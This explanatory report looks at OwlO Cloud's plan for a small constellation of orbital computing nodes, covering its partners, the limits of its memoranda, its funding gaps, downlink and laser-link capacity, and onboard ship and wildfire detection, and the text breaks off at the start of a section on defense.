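# OwlO Cloud's plan for an orbital AI data center

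## What did OwlO Cloud announce?

OwlO Cloud is a Luxembourg startup that wants to run computers on satellites and sell their capacity to the European space sector. It made its first public appearance in mid-November 2026 with a plan for more than ten of these satellites, which it calls Orbital Cloud Nodes, by 2030. The company has signed memoranda of understanding with the satellite maker Thales Alenia Space and with Edge Aerospace, a Luxembourg startup whose computers the nodes would use. Such memoranda usually carry no binding order or payment.

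The figures come second-hand from ServerNews' *Европейский стартап OwlO Cloud анонсировал создание орбитального ИИ ЦОД* (2026), a 14 November article that retells in Russian a report by the trade publication Data Centre Dynamics. The remarks of the chief executive, Jason Aspiotis, have therefore been translated. This matters little for a round number like ten satellites, but more for a phrase like "megawatt scale", because translation can obscure whether he was making a promise or expressing a hope.

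### Low Earth orbit, the downlink and the edge

Low Earth orbit extends up to about 2,000 km above the ground. Most satellites that photograph the Earth or carry internet traffic fly there. The imaging satellites usually fly at a few hundred kilometers and circle the Earth in about an hour and a half. Each pass over a ground station lasts only minutes, and any data the satellite can't downlink, or transmit to the ground, in that time must wait for a later pass.

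An analyst may have to wait up to 24 hours after a satellite takes an image to work on it, according to EU Space's *Orbital Data Centres workshop looks into the prospects of sovereign computing* (2026), an account of a May meeting in Brussels. Problems on the ground add to the delay. *Deep Tech to Space* (2026) lists limited ground station capacity, complicated scheduling and the risk of congested links as the number of satellites grows.

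One response is edge computing, which means processing data close to where it arises instead of in a distant data center. For example, a doorbell camera can recognize a person by itself and send its owner a short alert instead of an hour of video. In space, the closest option is onboard processing, where the satellite that took the picture also processes it. A separate computing satellite is one step further away, and the imaging satellite sends it data over an inter-satellite link, which is a radio or laser connection between two spacecraft. *Deep Tech to Space* uses "space data center" for roughly this arrangement, a platform shared by many customers that processes data in orbit for other satellites and for users on the ground.

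Today a satellite observes and sends its data down, a ground center processes the data, someone decides what to do, and a new command goes up. The European Space Agency (ESA), in *From Space Data to Orbital Intelligence* (2026), says this takes hours and expects it to take minutes if the processing and decision happen in orbit. ESA is still studying whether and how to build such a system, so the shorter time is an aim that nobody has yet measured on a working network.

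Inference is the AI work best suited to such a satellite. *Orbital data centers beyond the grid*, by the consultancy Bain, defines it as "running trained AI models to generate outputs". For example, a model trained to recognize ships receives a new image of a strait and marks the ships in it. Training, the earlier stage in which the model learns from a large collection of examples, takes far more computation. Bain expects early orbital systems to handle inference better than training, because training needs many chips to exchange data with almost no delay, which is difficult over current links between satellites.

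Operators measure a data center's size in electric power, since power and cooling limit how many chips it can run. A toaster draws about a kilowatt. A megawatt is a thousand kilowatts, roughly the average use of 800 American homes, and a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts. Power is only a rough measure of computing capacity because newer chips do more calculations with the same power, so two 10-kilowatt satellites of different ages may differ a good deal in capacity.

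### Two things under one name

"Orbital data center" can mean a small computing satellite, or a loose network of them, that processes data other satellites have collected. It can also mean a solar-powered array large enough to take over AI work from data centers on Earth. Vale (2026) writes in *What if AI data centres were put in space?*, a research note for the European Parliament, that the idea began with processing observation data and supporting space missions, then moved quickly to AI data centers for users on the ground.

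Researchers make much the same distinction. *Toward Communication-Efficient Space Data Centers* (2026) separates processing data collected in orbit, which reduces downlink traffic and often has to be quick, from work that users send up from the ground, such as training large models, which can take longer to return results. *Orbital Data Centers* (2026) classifies computing by what is saved by doing it in orbit. If the source data are already in space, computing there cuts the traffic to Earth. A computer aboard a relay or broadband network shares that network's mass and communication costs. General computing for customers on Earth offers neither saving, so the paper treats it as the "stress case". OwlO emphasizes sending less data down, which means it is planning for data that are already in space.

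The number of satellites doesn't reliably show which version of an orbital data center a company has in mind. NSDPI's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from a national security institute at the University of Virginia, contrasts a monolithic design, one enormous satellite with solar panels kilometers long, with a constellation of smaller satellites that communicate with one another. A constellation can be used for large-scale AI computing or for processing data from satellite sensors. SpaceX has applied to US regulators for up to a million satellites to do AI computing on a massive scale. *Europe and UAE plan $1 billion orbital data center* (Amir, 2026) describes a network of 50 Earth observation satellites that would run AI models on data from satellite sensors, and its headline refers to the whole network as one data center.

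Power is a better guide to scale, and by that measure an OwlO node is small. Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026) gives a figure of 150 kilowatts for AI1, SpaceX's first satellite design for an orbital data center. Vale notes that the American startup Starcloud envisions a 5-gigawatt data center with solar panels 4 km on a side.

| Satellite or data center | Power | Number of 10-kilowatt nodes with the same power | Source |
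|---|---|---|---|
| One OwlO node | about 10 kW | 1 | ServerNews |
| Small satellite with the equivalent of one server rack | 28 kW | about 3 | Vale |
| SpaceX's AI1 satellite | 150 kW | 15 | Tech Times |
| Hyperscale data center on Earth, as an example | 100 MW | 10,000 | NSDPI |
| Largest data centers under construction on Earth | about 1 GW | 100,000 | Vale |
| Starcloud's proposed design | 5 GW | 500,000 | Vale |

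These comparisons only give a sense of scale. For instance, the 28 kilowatts is the output of a set of solar panels, while ServerNews does not specify whether OwlO's 10 kilowatts covers the whole satellite or only its computers.

Analysts disagree about which work will go to orbit first. NSDPI regards AI training and large simulations as the strongest near-term use because these jobs run in batches and can tolerate the delay of a satellite connection. Bain favors inference because of the delay between chips on separate satellites. That delay would be much less of a problem on a single satellite big enough to hold all the chips, but nobody has flown one that size. Jarosław Jaworski, the chief executive of Edge Aerospace, is closer to Bain's view. In *ESA Taps Edge Aerospace for Space Cloud Contract*, he told the space news outlet Payload that he thinks only SpaceX could move part of AI training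 to space, and that the strength of orbital data centers is being close to other satellites. Jaworski sells computers for that purpose, so his view calls for some caution, though it also concedes the larger market to a competitor.

Some designs combine small satellites with larger computing systems. *Heterogeneous Space Data Centers* (2026) raises the question of whether every satellite needs the power and cooling for full-scale training. It proposes a mix in which small nodes could take urgent jobs near the source of the data while a few large ones do the heavy computation. *Space AI Infrastructure* (2026) pairs tight formations of computing satellites with a separate layer of edge satellites. The edge satellites in that design serve people on the ground, so small satellites do not always serve other spacecraft.

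OwlO's plan belongs with the small nodes that serve other satellites, although headlines could easily suggest otherwise. The ServerNews headline refers to a single "orbital AI data center". Beyond that headline, the article doesn't link OwlO's satellites to any particular AI model or chip. It also ends with much larger projects: applications or plans for 20,000 satellites from the startup Cowboy Space, 51,000 from Blue Origin and a million from SpaceX.

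OwlO is not the first company to use the term "orbital data center" loosely. Axiom Space (2025), an American space company, used the name "Orbital Data Center" for two nodes that it planned to launch by the end of that year. Data Centre Dynamics asked in *Orbital data centers?* whether "just distributed LEO compute" (LEO is low Earth orbit) might be a better name. It is probably a better name for what OwlO plans.

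Work toward the large arrays has meanwhile progressed to building hardware. On 1 October, Google launched a prototype satellite with four of its own AI chips (Rojas, 2026, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*). *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026) describes a computing platform, made public at the start of December, that Nvidia and SpaceX designed for SpaceX's Starmind satellites. OwlO has announced a far smaller machine for a different customer, and its prospects do not depend on the success of either project.

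### Ten kilowatts, a megawatt and tens of megawatts

The announcement gives three power figures, each for something different. The smallest, about 10 kilowatts, is for one node. OwlO intends to use computing systems that Edge Aerospace is developing for orbital data centers, each of several kilowatts. ServerNews does not give the number of systems per node, but one or a few of that size would account for the 10 kilowatts.

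From 2030, OwlO intends to offer the European space sector flexible, megawatt-scale computing capacity. Ten 10-kilowatt nodes would total only a tenth of a megawatt, but Aspiotis speaks of adding capacity as demand grows, over the next few years and into the early 2030s. This suggests that the ten or so satellites are a start and that megawatt-scale capacity would come later in the 2030s.

The largest figure, tens of megawatts by 2035, is OwlO's forecast of market demand for orbital computing. The company has not committed to supplying that much itself, and ServerNews does not report how OwlO arrived at the forecast.

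OwlO plans to serve customers in defense, civil public services, science and commerce. It lists Earth observation, maritime monitoring, emergency response and security as uses. Delays can make all of these less valuable, and the company says it will focus on near-real-time work. According to Payload, Jaworski describes similar customers for Edge's computers, who would pay a premium for speed and global reach.

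This explains why OwlO wants customers to judge its economics by the cost of sending exabytes of data to Earth, and by the loss when data go unprocessed during the hours when someone could have used them, rather than by the price of a unit of computing. An exabyte is a million terabytes. *Orbital data centres are the new space cloud layer*, by the consultancy Analysys Mason, forecasts that data traffic connected with orbital data centers will reach 379 petabytes by 2035, a little over a third of an exabyte. That figure covers traffic involving orbital data centers, while OwlO is referring to data that satellites would otherwise send down, so the two aren't directly comparable. Still, the forecast suggests that even in 2035 such centers would handle only a modest part of the data OwlO has in mind.

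Aspiotis also wants to prove on specific uses that the idea works technically and pays before the company moves to large-scale infrastructure. Participants in the Brussels workshop similarly concluded that small demonstrations in orbit should come first. EU Space reports that speakers there thought full operational deployment of orbital data centers was at least decades away. They were considering a wide range of concepts, up to single giant structures, and a network of ten small nodes is much less ambitious. Thales Alenia Space has a shorter schedule for another project. It plans a computing infrastructure in orbit with the American network company Cisco, with full operations in the early 2030s, according to Euronews' *Is space the next home for Europe's data centres?* (2026).

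### What the company does not claim, and what it has not disclosed

OwlO does not claim that orbital data centers can replace those on the ground, and it does not plan to compete with them or match their prices. It leaves the problem of very large satellite arrays to others. It calls this approach pragmatic and emphasizes technological sovereignty, which here means Europe's ability to run computing on infrastructure under its own control and law. The workshop in Brussels similarly saw orbital data centers in general as a possible addition to Europe's computing, with existing centers on the ground remaining in place.

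These disclaimers narrow what the company has to prove. OwlO is selling speed and a smaller downlink, so the usual objection to large arrays, which compares their price with that of a ground data center, doesn't settle whether its service is worth buying. But OwlO's price will still have to compare well with what a satellite operator would pay to put a better computer on its own satellite or use more ground stations.

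The company declined to comment on funding. The ServerNews account also contains no launch date for a first node, no launch provider, no price and no named customer. Funding is the most serious omission, because OwlO would have to pay for satellites and launches well before the first node could earn anything.

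## Who is behind the plan, and how firm are the partners' commitments?

ServerNews names only one person connected with OwlO Cloud, its chief executive, Jason Aspiotis. He previously ran the orbital data center program at Axiom Space, an American company that is building a commercial space station. The article doesn't name any investors or say when OwlO was founded or how it is registered. Luxembourg companies have to file their articles and the names of their managers in a public register, so a prospective customer should be able to learn more there than from the announcement.

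For now, then, the case for OwlO rests on Aspiotis's record and on the two companies that signed memoranda with it.

### Aspiotis at Axiom Space

Aspiotis has degrees in astrophysics, physics and engineering management. Terrapinn's *Jason Aspiotis*, a conference biography, lists earlier jobs as a chief engineer at the defense contractor Raytheon, a senior associate at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton and chief executive of Finsophy. At Axiom he was responsible for developing orbital data centers and making money from them.

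Axiom's program began in April 2022, when Axiom and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, installed an AWS Snowcone on the International Space Station. The Snowcone is a small, rugged device that stores and processes data in places with poor connections. Axiom was still using it for demonstrations with several partners a year and a half later (Axiom Space, 2023).

Axiom's next step was a prototype of its own, AxDCU-1, which runs software from the American company Red Hat. Axiom Space first planned to launch it in 2024 and to follow it with a server rack of about half a cubic meter by 2027. Aspiotis said at the time that the prototype would let the company test uses "at a sub scale" while it gained experience of flying the hardware. The launch slipped to spring 2025, and the prototype went up that August, as Axiom Space (2025) reported in September. Aspiotis's plan for OwlO also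 starts with specific uses and leaves large infrastructure for later.

By then the company was also planning nodes away from any space station. In April 2025 Axiom Space announced the first two, and Aspiotis presented them as an early step toward "a multitude of free-flyer ODC [orbital data center] nodes". They were due by the end of the year and reached orbit on 11 January 2026, according to Introl's *The Orbital Data Center Race* (2026). Axiom put them on Kepler Communications' satellites rather than its own. Kepler's constellation relays data between spacecraft by laser, and Axiom took options to buy more room on it.

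Delays like these are ordinary in the space industry. The prototype was at least seven months late, and the two nodes were less than two weeks late. Aspiotis is also one of the few people who have taken an orbital data center project through the whole process more than once, from finding partners to getting a computer into orbit. He may know the customers too, since Axiom's chief executive, Kam Ghaffarian, said in April 2025 that the company already had agreements with users around the world.

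A company that operates its own satellites has to staff a control room, steer clear of debris, hold radio licenses and replace spacecraft that fail. Axiom's announcements don't show Aspiotis's team doing any of this. The Snowcone and AxDCU-1 could rely on the space station for power, cooling and a connection to the ground, and Kepler's satellites carry the two later nodes. For another node, which Axiom planned to put on the space station in 2027, Spacebilt led the engineering, while others supplied the storage, the processors and the laser terminal. Axiom's hardware, contracts and engineers presumably stayed with Axiom when Aspiotis left.

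Axiom made a bolder claim for his earlier program than OwlO makes for its plan. In its April 2025 announcement, Axiom anticipated growth "from kilowatts to megawatts" and promised customers "a viable alternative to resource-intensive terrestrial datacenters". OwlO also plans for megawatts but doesn't present itself as an alternative to data centers on the ground. This suggests that he is now pitching the idea more cautiously, though he may not have changed his mind, since the earlier wording was Axiom's and not necessarily his.

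### Thales Alenia Space and its accelerator

Thales Alenia Space is much larger than OwlO's other partner. The French group Thales owns 67% of it and the Italian group Leonardo owns 33%. It has worked for more than 40 years on spacecraft and systems for telecommunications, navigation, Earth observation and science, according to the Luxembourg Space Agency's *Thales Alenia Space Luxembourg*. It is also building two pressurized modules for Axiom's space station, according to its own *The Space Business Catalyst*. This means it was already a supplier to Aspiotis's former employer, but there is no public evidence that this led to the memorandum.

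The company has its own interest in orbital computing. It coordinated ASCEND, a 16-month EU-funded study, which found that data centers in space are a promising alternative to those on the ground but that more research is needed, according to EU Space. It has worked with Microsoft on a demonstration of edge computing in orbit, and its Luxembourg branch has a proof of concept for an edge computing platform. It could almost certainly build a 10-kilowatt satellite. But it doesn't need OwlO to enter this market, and it already has a separate project with Cisco.

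According to ServerNews, OwlO took part in Thales Alenia Space's startup accelerator. The article doesn't name the program, but it was probably the Space Business Catalyst, which the company set up in July 2023 (Thales Alenia Space, 2023). The accelerator works from the company's sites in Toulouse and Turin. Via Satellite's *Thales Alenia Space Opens Space Business Accelerator* (2023) reported that it opened with ten startups and offered them introductions and technical, commercial and financial support.

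A place in such a program could mean a good deal or very little. *Space Business Catalyst*, Thales Alenia Space's article for the accelerator's first anniversary, lists investments through Thales Corporate Ventures as part of the program's work, but neither company has said that OwlO received one. Thales Alenia Space counts links with more than 700 startups and joint projects with more than 150 of them, so most of these links have not led to a joint project. OwlO's participation suggests that people who build satellites thought the plan worth some of their time. That is useful to a new company, but it is far short of an agreement to build ten satellites.

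### Edge Aerospace

Edge Aerospace is far smaller and only two years old, but OwlO's plan depends on it more directly because Edge's computers would do the work that OwlO wants to sell. Aaron Kemmer, Jarosław Jaworski and Rafał Graczyk founded the company in September 2024. The International Astronautical Federation's member profile, *Edge Aerospace*, traces the founders' background to the American space companies Made In Space and Redwire. The company has bases in Luxembourg and the United States.

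Space computers have traditionally used special radiation-resistant chips, which are expensive and years behind the chips in ordinary servers. Edge instead uses commercial processors and adds mechanisms that detect radiation faults and recover from them. This should make the computers cheaper and more up to date, and make it easier for customers to develop software in a data center on the ground and then run it in orbit. Edge launched its first demonstration in March 2026 on a SpaceX rocket shared with other customers, and Payload reports that the flight showed Edge can operate data-processing systems in orbit.

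Most of Edge's known European backing comes from public bodies. Payload lists a contract under ESA's Space Cloud program and four more with ESA, the European Defence Fund, the Luxembourg Space Agency and Luxembourg's defense ministry. But Jaworski told Payload that 90% of Edge's commercial contracts had come from the United States, where the company planned to open a facility in June. If OwlO has the money, it would therefore be an unusual customer for Edge, as a European business buying with private funds.

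Luxinnovation's *Edge Aerospace*, an entry in Luxembourg's defense industry catalog, lists five types of data processing unit and three types of network switch. It also gives the second quarter of 2025 as the target for a first flight, a date Edge missed by at least eight months. Edge is still developing the multi-kilowatt systems for OwlO, which go beyond the products in the catalog. If Edge is late again, OwlO will be late too, unless it finds another supplier.

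The Space Cloud contract pays Edge to study orbital data centers by drawing up an architecture, a roadmap of uses and an assessment of whether the centers can make money. Jaworski told Payload that the first goal, for both ESA and Edge, was to find out analytically "if [orbital data centers] make sense". He thinks nobody has fully worked out the economics yet, and that the near-term opportunity is in processing data collected in orbit so that less has to be sent to the ground.

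Edge, which is to supply OwlO's computers, is also studying for ESA whether a business like OwlO's is viable. The two activities are compatible, since a memorandum requires little of Edge and the study may help it design a better product. Edge has an interest in a favorable answer, so a discouraging one would be especially informative. OwlO's investors have reason to read the study before they pay for ten satellites.

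### What a memorandum of understanding commits each side to

A memorandum of understanding usually records what two parties hope to do together and how they will explore it, without obliging either to buy, build or pay for anything. Some clauses can still be binding, typically those on confidentiality, the division of costs and governing law. A court may also treat the memorandum as a contract, whatever its title, if it sets out definite obligations and the parties meant to be bound by them. In many European legal systems, a party that negotiates in bad faith can also owe the other side its wasted costs, though seldom its expected profit.

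ServerNews reports that OwlO signed its two memoranda but gives none of their terms. Other memoranda involving Thales Alenia Space or its owners give an idea of the range:

- In June 2025 Thales Alenia Space signed one with ESA and the American company Blue Origin. They agreed to "explore opportunities" for Europeans to use Orbital Reef, a planned space station, according to SatNews' *European Space Agency, Thales Alenia Space + Blue Origin to explore collaboration* (2025).
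- One with the French startup Exotrail names a definite product, a system for controlling constellations of small satellites, as Thales Alenia Space announced.
- In October 2025 Airbus, Leonardo and Thales signed one to combine their space businesses in a new company. Even in a deal of that size, Airbus (2025) described the new company as one that "could be operational in 2027", subject to regulators' approval and other conditions.

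If the merger goes through, Thales Alenia Space will become part of a larger group just when OwlO would need to order its satellites. The new owners might value a small customer with a new idea, or they might drop side projects while they reorganize. Nobody outside the three companies can say much about this yet.

A memorandum is nonetheless normal for a startup at this stage. Investors want evidence that a credible manufacturer will build the satellites, while the manufacturer wants to see money before it assigns engineers. A memorandum lets both sides make some progress before either commits. It requires little of Thales Alenia Space and Edge and keeps them in contact with a possible customer.

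### The steps that remain

Getting from these memoranda to a working node takes several steps that cost far more than signing a document. The steps overlap in practice, and a company may well have made progress it hasn't announced. The table compares them with what ServerNews reports about OwlO.

| Step | What it involves | Publicly confirmed for OwlO? |
|---|---|---|
| Memoranda | Partners state what they intend to do together | Yes, with Thales Alenia Space and Edge Aerospace |
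| Funding | Investors, lenders or public bodies commit money | No; the company declined to comment |
| Supply contracts | Manufacturers agree to a specification, price and delivery date for satellites and computers | No |
| Design reviews | Engineers check the design, first in outline and then in enough detail to start building | No |
| Launch contract | A launch company reserves room on a rocket | No |
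| License | Authorities permit the operator to fly the satellites and use radio frequencies | No |

The license is probably not the hardest of these. Luxembourg has had a law on space activities since 2020 and has experience with small operators. It licensed the satellite company OQ Technology in March 2023, according to the encyclopedia article *OQ Technology*.

The supply contracts are more urgent. A new satellite design often takes two or three years from contract to launch, so OwlO would probably have to order its satellites by about the end of 2027 to have more than ten in orbit by 2030. Launches could also be hard to book. Dina (2026) reports in *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres* that SpaceX will retire its Falcon 9 rocket in 2028 and that the hard part for Starcloud will be booking launches after that. OwlO would need rockets in the same years and, as far as anyone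 knows, has less to spend.

Other companies in the field have been more open about money. Starcloud raised $250 million in August 2026 at a valuation of $2.3 billion, with Nvidia among the investors. Nova Lux Orbital, another Luxembourg startup, wants to use AI to process satellite data in orbit. It plans to raise €5 million for a first demonstration in 2027, according to Paperjam's *Sven the pirate sets sail for space*.

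Kepler is perhaps the most useful comparison, because the January 2026 launch that carried Axiom's nodes also put ten Kepler relay satellites into orbit, each with some computing hardware on board. Introl puts Kepler's total funding at more than $233 million over seven rounds. That total is not an estimate of what OwlO needs, because it also paid for Kepler's other work and relay satellites differ from OwlO's nodes. Still, a sum that large makes it hard to believe that OwlO could build its constellation on anything like Nova Lux Orbital's €5 million, though that might pay for a demonstration.

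## What work would the satellites do?

Satellite operators collect more data than they can send to the ground, and much of what they do send arrives too late to act on. OwlO's nodes are meant to ease both problems, but a service that solves one may do little for the other.

### The downlink bottleneck

Because the Earth turns beneath a satellite's path, most ground stations can contact the satellite on only some of its orbits. Operators often put stations near the poles, where a satellite in a polar orbit passes on every orbit. According to *Trabant* (2025), a paper on software for shared computers in orbit, a typical Earth observation satellite sends down between a few hundred megabytes and a few gigabytes per pass.

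*Deep Tech to Space* gives tens to hundreds of megabits per second as the usual download speed during a pass. The best satellites peak at several gigabits per second. (A byte is eight bits, so a link of one gigabit per second takes eight seconds to move a gigabyte.) More ground stations would help, but remote and polar sites are expensive, and each new station makes radio frequencies harder to allocate. Lasers carry more data than radio, but clouds block them on the way down.

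*BIER-DC* (2026), a paper on networks of computing satellites, notes that ground stations may capture as little as 2% of the available hyperspectral observations. This is an extreme case, because hyperspectral cameras record a scene in many narrow color bands. With more ordinary images, satellites can discard the least useful ones before sending the rest. *OrbitChain* (2025) simulated constellations that discarded half of their data this way and found that they still could not send down all the remaining data.

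EU Space reports a delay of up to 24 hours. That presumably includes processing and distribution on the ground as well as the wait for a pass, so a faster downlink alone would not remove all of it.

### A ship-detection job from start to finish

Suppose a coast guard wants to know which ships are lying off a port. In ServerNews's reporting, OwlO describes such a job only in outline, but similar systems suggest how the rest would work. Axiom Space's web page *Orbital Data Centers* describes a satellite that sends raw data to a nearby node by laser or through a relay satellite. *In-orbit demonstration of object-based change detection applied to the maritime domain* (Castro Traba, Hendrix and colleagues, 2026) explains how CogniSAT-6, a small satellite with an AI computer from Ubotica, finds ships and sends down a list of them.

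| Step | What passes to the next step | What can fail | Has OwlO described it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A satellite photographs the port or scans it with radar | A raw image, often gigabytes in size | Cloud hides the ships from a camera; the satellite points slightly off target | In outline: maritime monitoring is one of its uses |
| The satellite sends the image to a node | The same image, by laser or radio | No node is in range; the two terminals are incompatible; the Sun blinds a laser receiver | No; inferred from Axiom's page and *Deep Tech to Space* |
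| The node stores the image and queues the job | The image, when its turn comes | The queue or the storage is full | No; inferred from how shared computers work |
| The node runs a detection model | A list of ships with positions and sizes | The model misses a ship or mistakes something else for one | In part: OwlO describes the computing, but the ship list is inferred from CogniSAT-6 |
| The node sends an alert to the coast guard | A short message | No relay satellite or ground station is in reach | In part: OwlO promises less data and a quick result, but the route is inferred |

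The second step is probably the hardest for a new company, because it depends on the customer's equipment. EU Space reports that speakers at the Brussels workshop noted a lack of common standards for orbital data centers, and *Deep Tech to Space* calls open standards for links between spacecraft essential. A satellite that launches without a suitable terminal cannot get one later. OwlO's first customers in 2030 would therefore mostly be operators who choose their equipment over the next few years, and they would have to plan for OwlO or a standard it supports.

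A node also has to be within laser range of the customer's satellite, and *Deep Tech to Space* assumes that lasers reach 3,000 km. ServerNews gives no orbits for the nodes, but a rough calculation shows how much the choice of orbit matters. Ten nodes spread evenly around a single orbit at an altitude of 600 km would be about 4,400 km apart. A customer's satellite flying in nearly the same plane would never be more than about 2,200 km from the nearest node, so it would always have one in range. A satellite at the same altitude whose orbit crosses the ring at right angles would have a node in range only about a quarter of the time.

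With the same 3,000 km range, the ten nodes could not reach one another. Closing the ring would take about 15 nodes, or lasers with a longer range, which exist. The network in *Deep Tech to Space* is much denser, with 200 satellites that have four laser links each. In a simulation, a message took 63 milliseconds on average to cross it, but this gives little idea of how OwlO's first ten nodes would perform.

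Even a node in range may be out of contact. *Deep Tech to Space* assumes that a laser link shuts down whenever a terminal points within 30 degrees of the Sun, because a widely used standard doesn't require terminals to work at those angles. A dense network can send the data by another route, but a small one would more often have to store them until a link is available.

A node in low Earth orbit passes over ground stations just as briefly as the satellite that took the picture, so a finished alert might also have to wait for the next pass. CogniSAT-6 avoids this wait by sending its alerts through an inter-satellite link. Another option is a large number of simple ground antennas, which are enough for very short messages. SVOM, a Chinese-French astronomy satellite that watches for sudden events such as exploding stars, sends its alerts to a network of VHF radio stations. *The VHF alert network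 of the SVOM mission* (2026) reports that 113 of 180 first alert messages arrived within 30 seconds of the event and all 180 within seven minutes.

### How much data the links can carry

In an illustrative case, a satellite collects 5 terabytes a day and makes eight 8-minute passes over ground stations, with a downlink of 1 gigabit per second. That gives it 64 minutes, or 3,840 seconds, of contact, enough to send 3,840 gigabits. This is 480 gigabytes, just under a tenth of what it collected. Sending everything would take about 11 hours of contact a day.

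A link to a node could be faster. *First Orbital Data Center Nodes Reach Space* (Crosley, 2026), a blog post from the data center company Introl, gives a speed of 2.5 gigabits per second for the laser links on Kepler's satellites. At that speed, transferring five terabytes (40,000 gigabits) would take 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, instead of 11 hours. The satellite can also use the link wherever a node is in range, not just over a ground station. But the link to the node is a bottleneck too. The satellite that crosses the ring at right angles would have about six hours of contact a day, which is enough to send its own data but leaves little time for interruptions.

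The limit is tighter when customers share a terminal. A single terminal running nonstop at 2.5 gigabits per second could receive 27 terabytes a day, the output of about five such satellites. In practice it would receive less, because it would spend time turning from one customer to the next.

Figures for a real link are less extreme but lead to the same conclusion. *FOOL* (2024), a paper on compressing satellite images with neural networks, gives a capacity of 90 gigabytes per pass for the link on WorldView-3, a commercial imaging satellite. The paper calculates that a satellite with this link would still have to shrink its data by a factor of 4.5 to send it all down, which implies about 405 gigabytes of data per pass.

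| | Illustrative satellite, per day | Satellite with WorldView-3's link, per pass |
|---|---|---|
| Data collected | 5,000 GB | about 405 GB |
| Data it can send to the ground | 480 GB | 90 GB |
| Share it can send | just under 10% | about 22% |
| Time to send everything to a node at 2.5 gigabits per second | 4.4 hours | about 22 minutes |

The node's computer could probably process images as fast as the link delivers them. *Deep Tech to Space* estimates that a common type of image-recognition network needs about 362 billion calculations for each megabyte of image. A link running at 2.5 gigabits per second delivers a little over 300 megabytes each second, so the node would have to do about 113 trillion calculations per second. The estimate is only good to an order of magnitude, but a single current data center chip can do several times that many low-precision calculations per second on less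 than a kilowatt, and a node would have about ten kilowatts. For a job like ship detection, OwlO may run short of link capacity well before it runs short of computing power. Much larger models or faster links would use more of that computing power. At the 100 gigabits per second that *Deep Tech to Space* assumes between its own nodes, the 5 terabytes would arrive in under seven minutes.

None of this matters much for a single urgent image. A 2-gigabyte image of a strait would take about 6 seconds to reach a node at 2.5 gigabits per second, and 16 seconds to reach a ground station at 1 gigabit per second. Most of the delay comes from waiting for a station to come into view and from handling the image on the ground. A coast guard that needs one strait checked quickly would be paying OwlO for prompt contact, which it could also get by other means, such as a relay satellite. An operator with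 a hyperspectral camera would be paying to send large volumes of data, so the speed of the link would be critical.

Some jobs require sending little data between satellites. In one wildfire-detection design in *Deep Tech to Space*, a scout satellite takes coarse images, with each pixel covering 100 meters, and sends them to a second satellite following behind. The second satellite processes the images and takes detailed pictures of anything suspicious. The scout produces only 630 kilobytes per second, so a 2.5-gigabit-per-second link could carry the output of hundreds of such scouts.

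### Ships

The most detailed results come from CogniSAT-6, which launched in March 2024. Castro Traba and colleagues had it photograph the same port twice, usually two or three days apart, and identify onboard which ships had arrived or left. After each picture, a model on the satellite marks the ships and records their positions, lengths and widths. The satellite then tries to match each ship in the first picture with one in the second.

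To do this, it scores each possible pair by adding up the distance between the two positions, the difference in length and the difference in width, each relative to the largest value allowed. A standard method, the Hungarian algorithm, picks the set of pairs with the lowest total score. It then discards pairs that do not fit the overall shift between the two pictures. Ships left unpaired have arrived or left, and only those go into the second alert.

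The team tested the method on ten pairs of images, seven on the ground and three in orbit. It measured precision, the share of the satellite's pairings that were correct, and recall, the share of the correct pairings that the satellite found. Both were above 0.8 for all but one pair of images. This is a good result for a small computer, but the team used a generous definition of "correct" that included pairings of two different ships of similar size in nearly the same place. When it counted only pairings of the same ship, confirmed by the ships' radio identity signals, precision fell to about a third in the worst cases. The difference hardly matters to a port measuring how full its anchorage is, but it matters a lot to a navy following one particular tanker. The tests also left out ships under 60 meters, and therefore most fishing boats, although illegal fishing is one of the main reasons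 for watching the sea from space.

Two of the failures in the table above occurred in one pair of images of Port Said, Egypt, from February 2026. Clouds covered most of the ships that the team could have checked. The satellite's estimate of where it was pointing was also so poor that it miscalculated the area the two images shared, and precision and recall were both zero at first. The satellite found 9 of 30 confirmed pairings only after the team removed the step that discards ships outside the shared area.

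The savings in data and time are easier to establish. Castro Traba and colleagues describe cutting the data from gigabytes of raw images to bytes of results, and the time from hours to minutes. *One Year of CogniSAT-6* (Byrne, 2025), an article on Ubotica's website, gives a time of ten minutes from taking an image to delivering the result, with a goal of under five. Computer Weekly's *Ubotica claims further breakthroughs in live earth satellite intelligence* reports that the satellite counted 142 ships off Khor Fakkan, in the United Arab Emirates, within minutes. The ships' positions and sizes fit into a few kilobytes.

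The ten minutes start when the satellite takes the picture, and in these tests the next picture came days later. If a ship left port an hour after the first picture, its departure would not have shown up until the next one. Faster processing can't shorten this gap. Shortening it requires more imaging satellites, which OwlO does not plan to supply. However, a shared node could combine results from several operators' satellites, which would cover a port more often than any one operator's satellites could.

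### Fires and floods

Wildfires are a good test of speed because a small fire is much easier to put out than a large one. The German company OroraTech runs satellites with heat-sensing cameras and onboard computers that detect fires and send down a file of a few kilobytes. OroraTech (2023) announced that alarms would reach customers within three minutes of the satellite passing over the affected area. A presentation by Rashkovetsky (2026) gave a global median of 49 minutes for one group of the company's satellites and promised under 10 minutes with the next generation. The two figures may not measure the same interval, but the gap is still a reason to treat OwlO's "near-real-time" as a goal until a node has delivered its first alerts.

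OroraTech has since moved closer to what OwlO plans. It put four sensors on Kepler's relay satellites, where Kepler's computers process the heat data and laser links carry the results onward. Alerts should take minutes, although the service was not yet active when SpaceQ's *New OroraTech thermal sensors leverage Kepler lasers to bypass downlink delays* described it. OroraTech's first results (2026) include a fire that burned for only about 100 minutes and that no other satellite in low Earth orbit detected. A weather satellite in a much higher orbit also detected it, but in far less detail. An alert delayed by 49 minutes would arrive when such a fire was at least about half over.

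Floods and burnt land change more slowly, so the benefit is smaller. Byrne reports that CogniSAT-6 ran a NASA model during the floods in Valencia, Spain, and estimated that water covered 21% of the area it observed. For IRIDE, Italy's Earth observation program, *Assessing the Added Value of Onboard Earth Observation Processing* (2026) forecasts that maps of burnt areas would arrive within minutes or hours, sooner than full images would. The maps would also help authorities enforce the law and assess ecological damage, but this work seldom requires a map within the first ten minutes.

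### Defense

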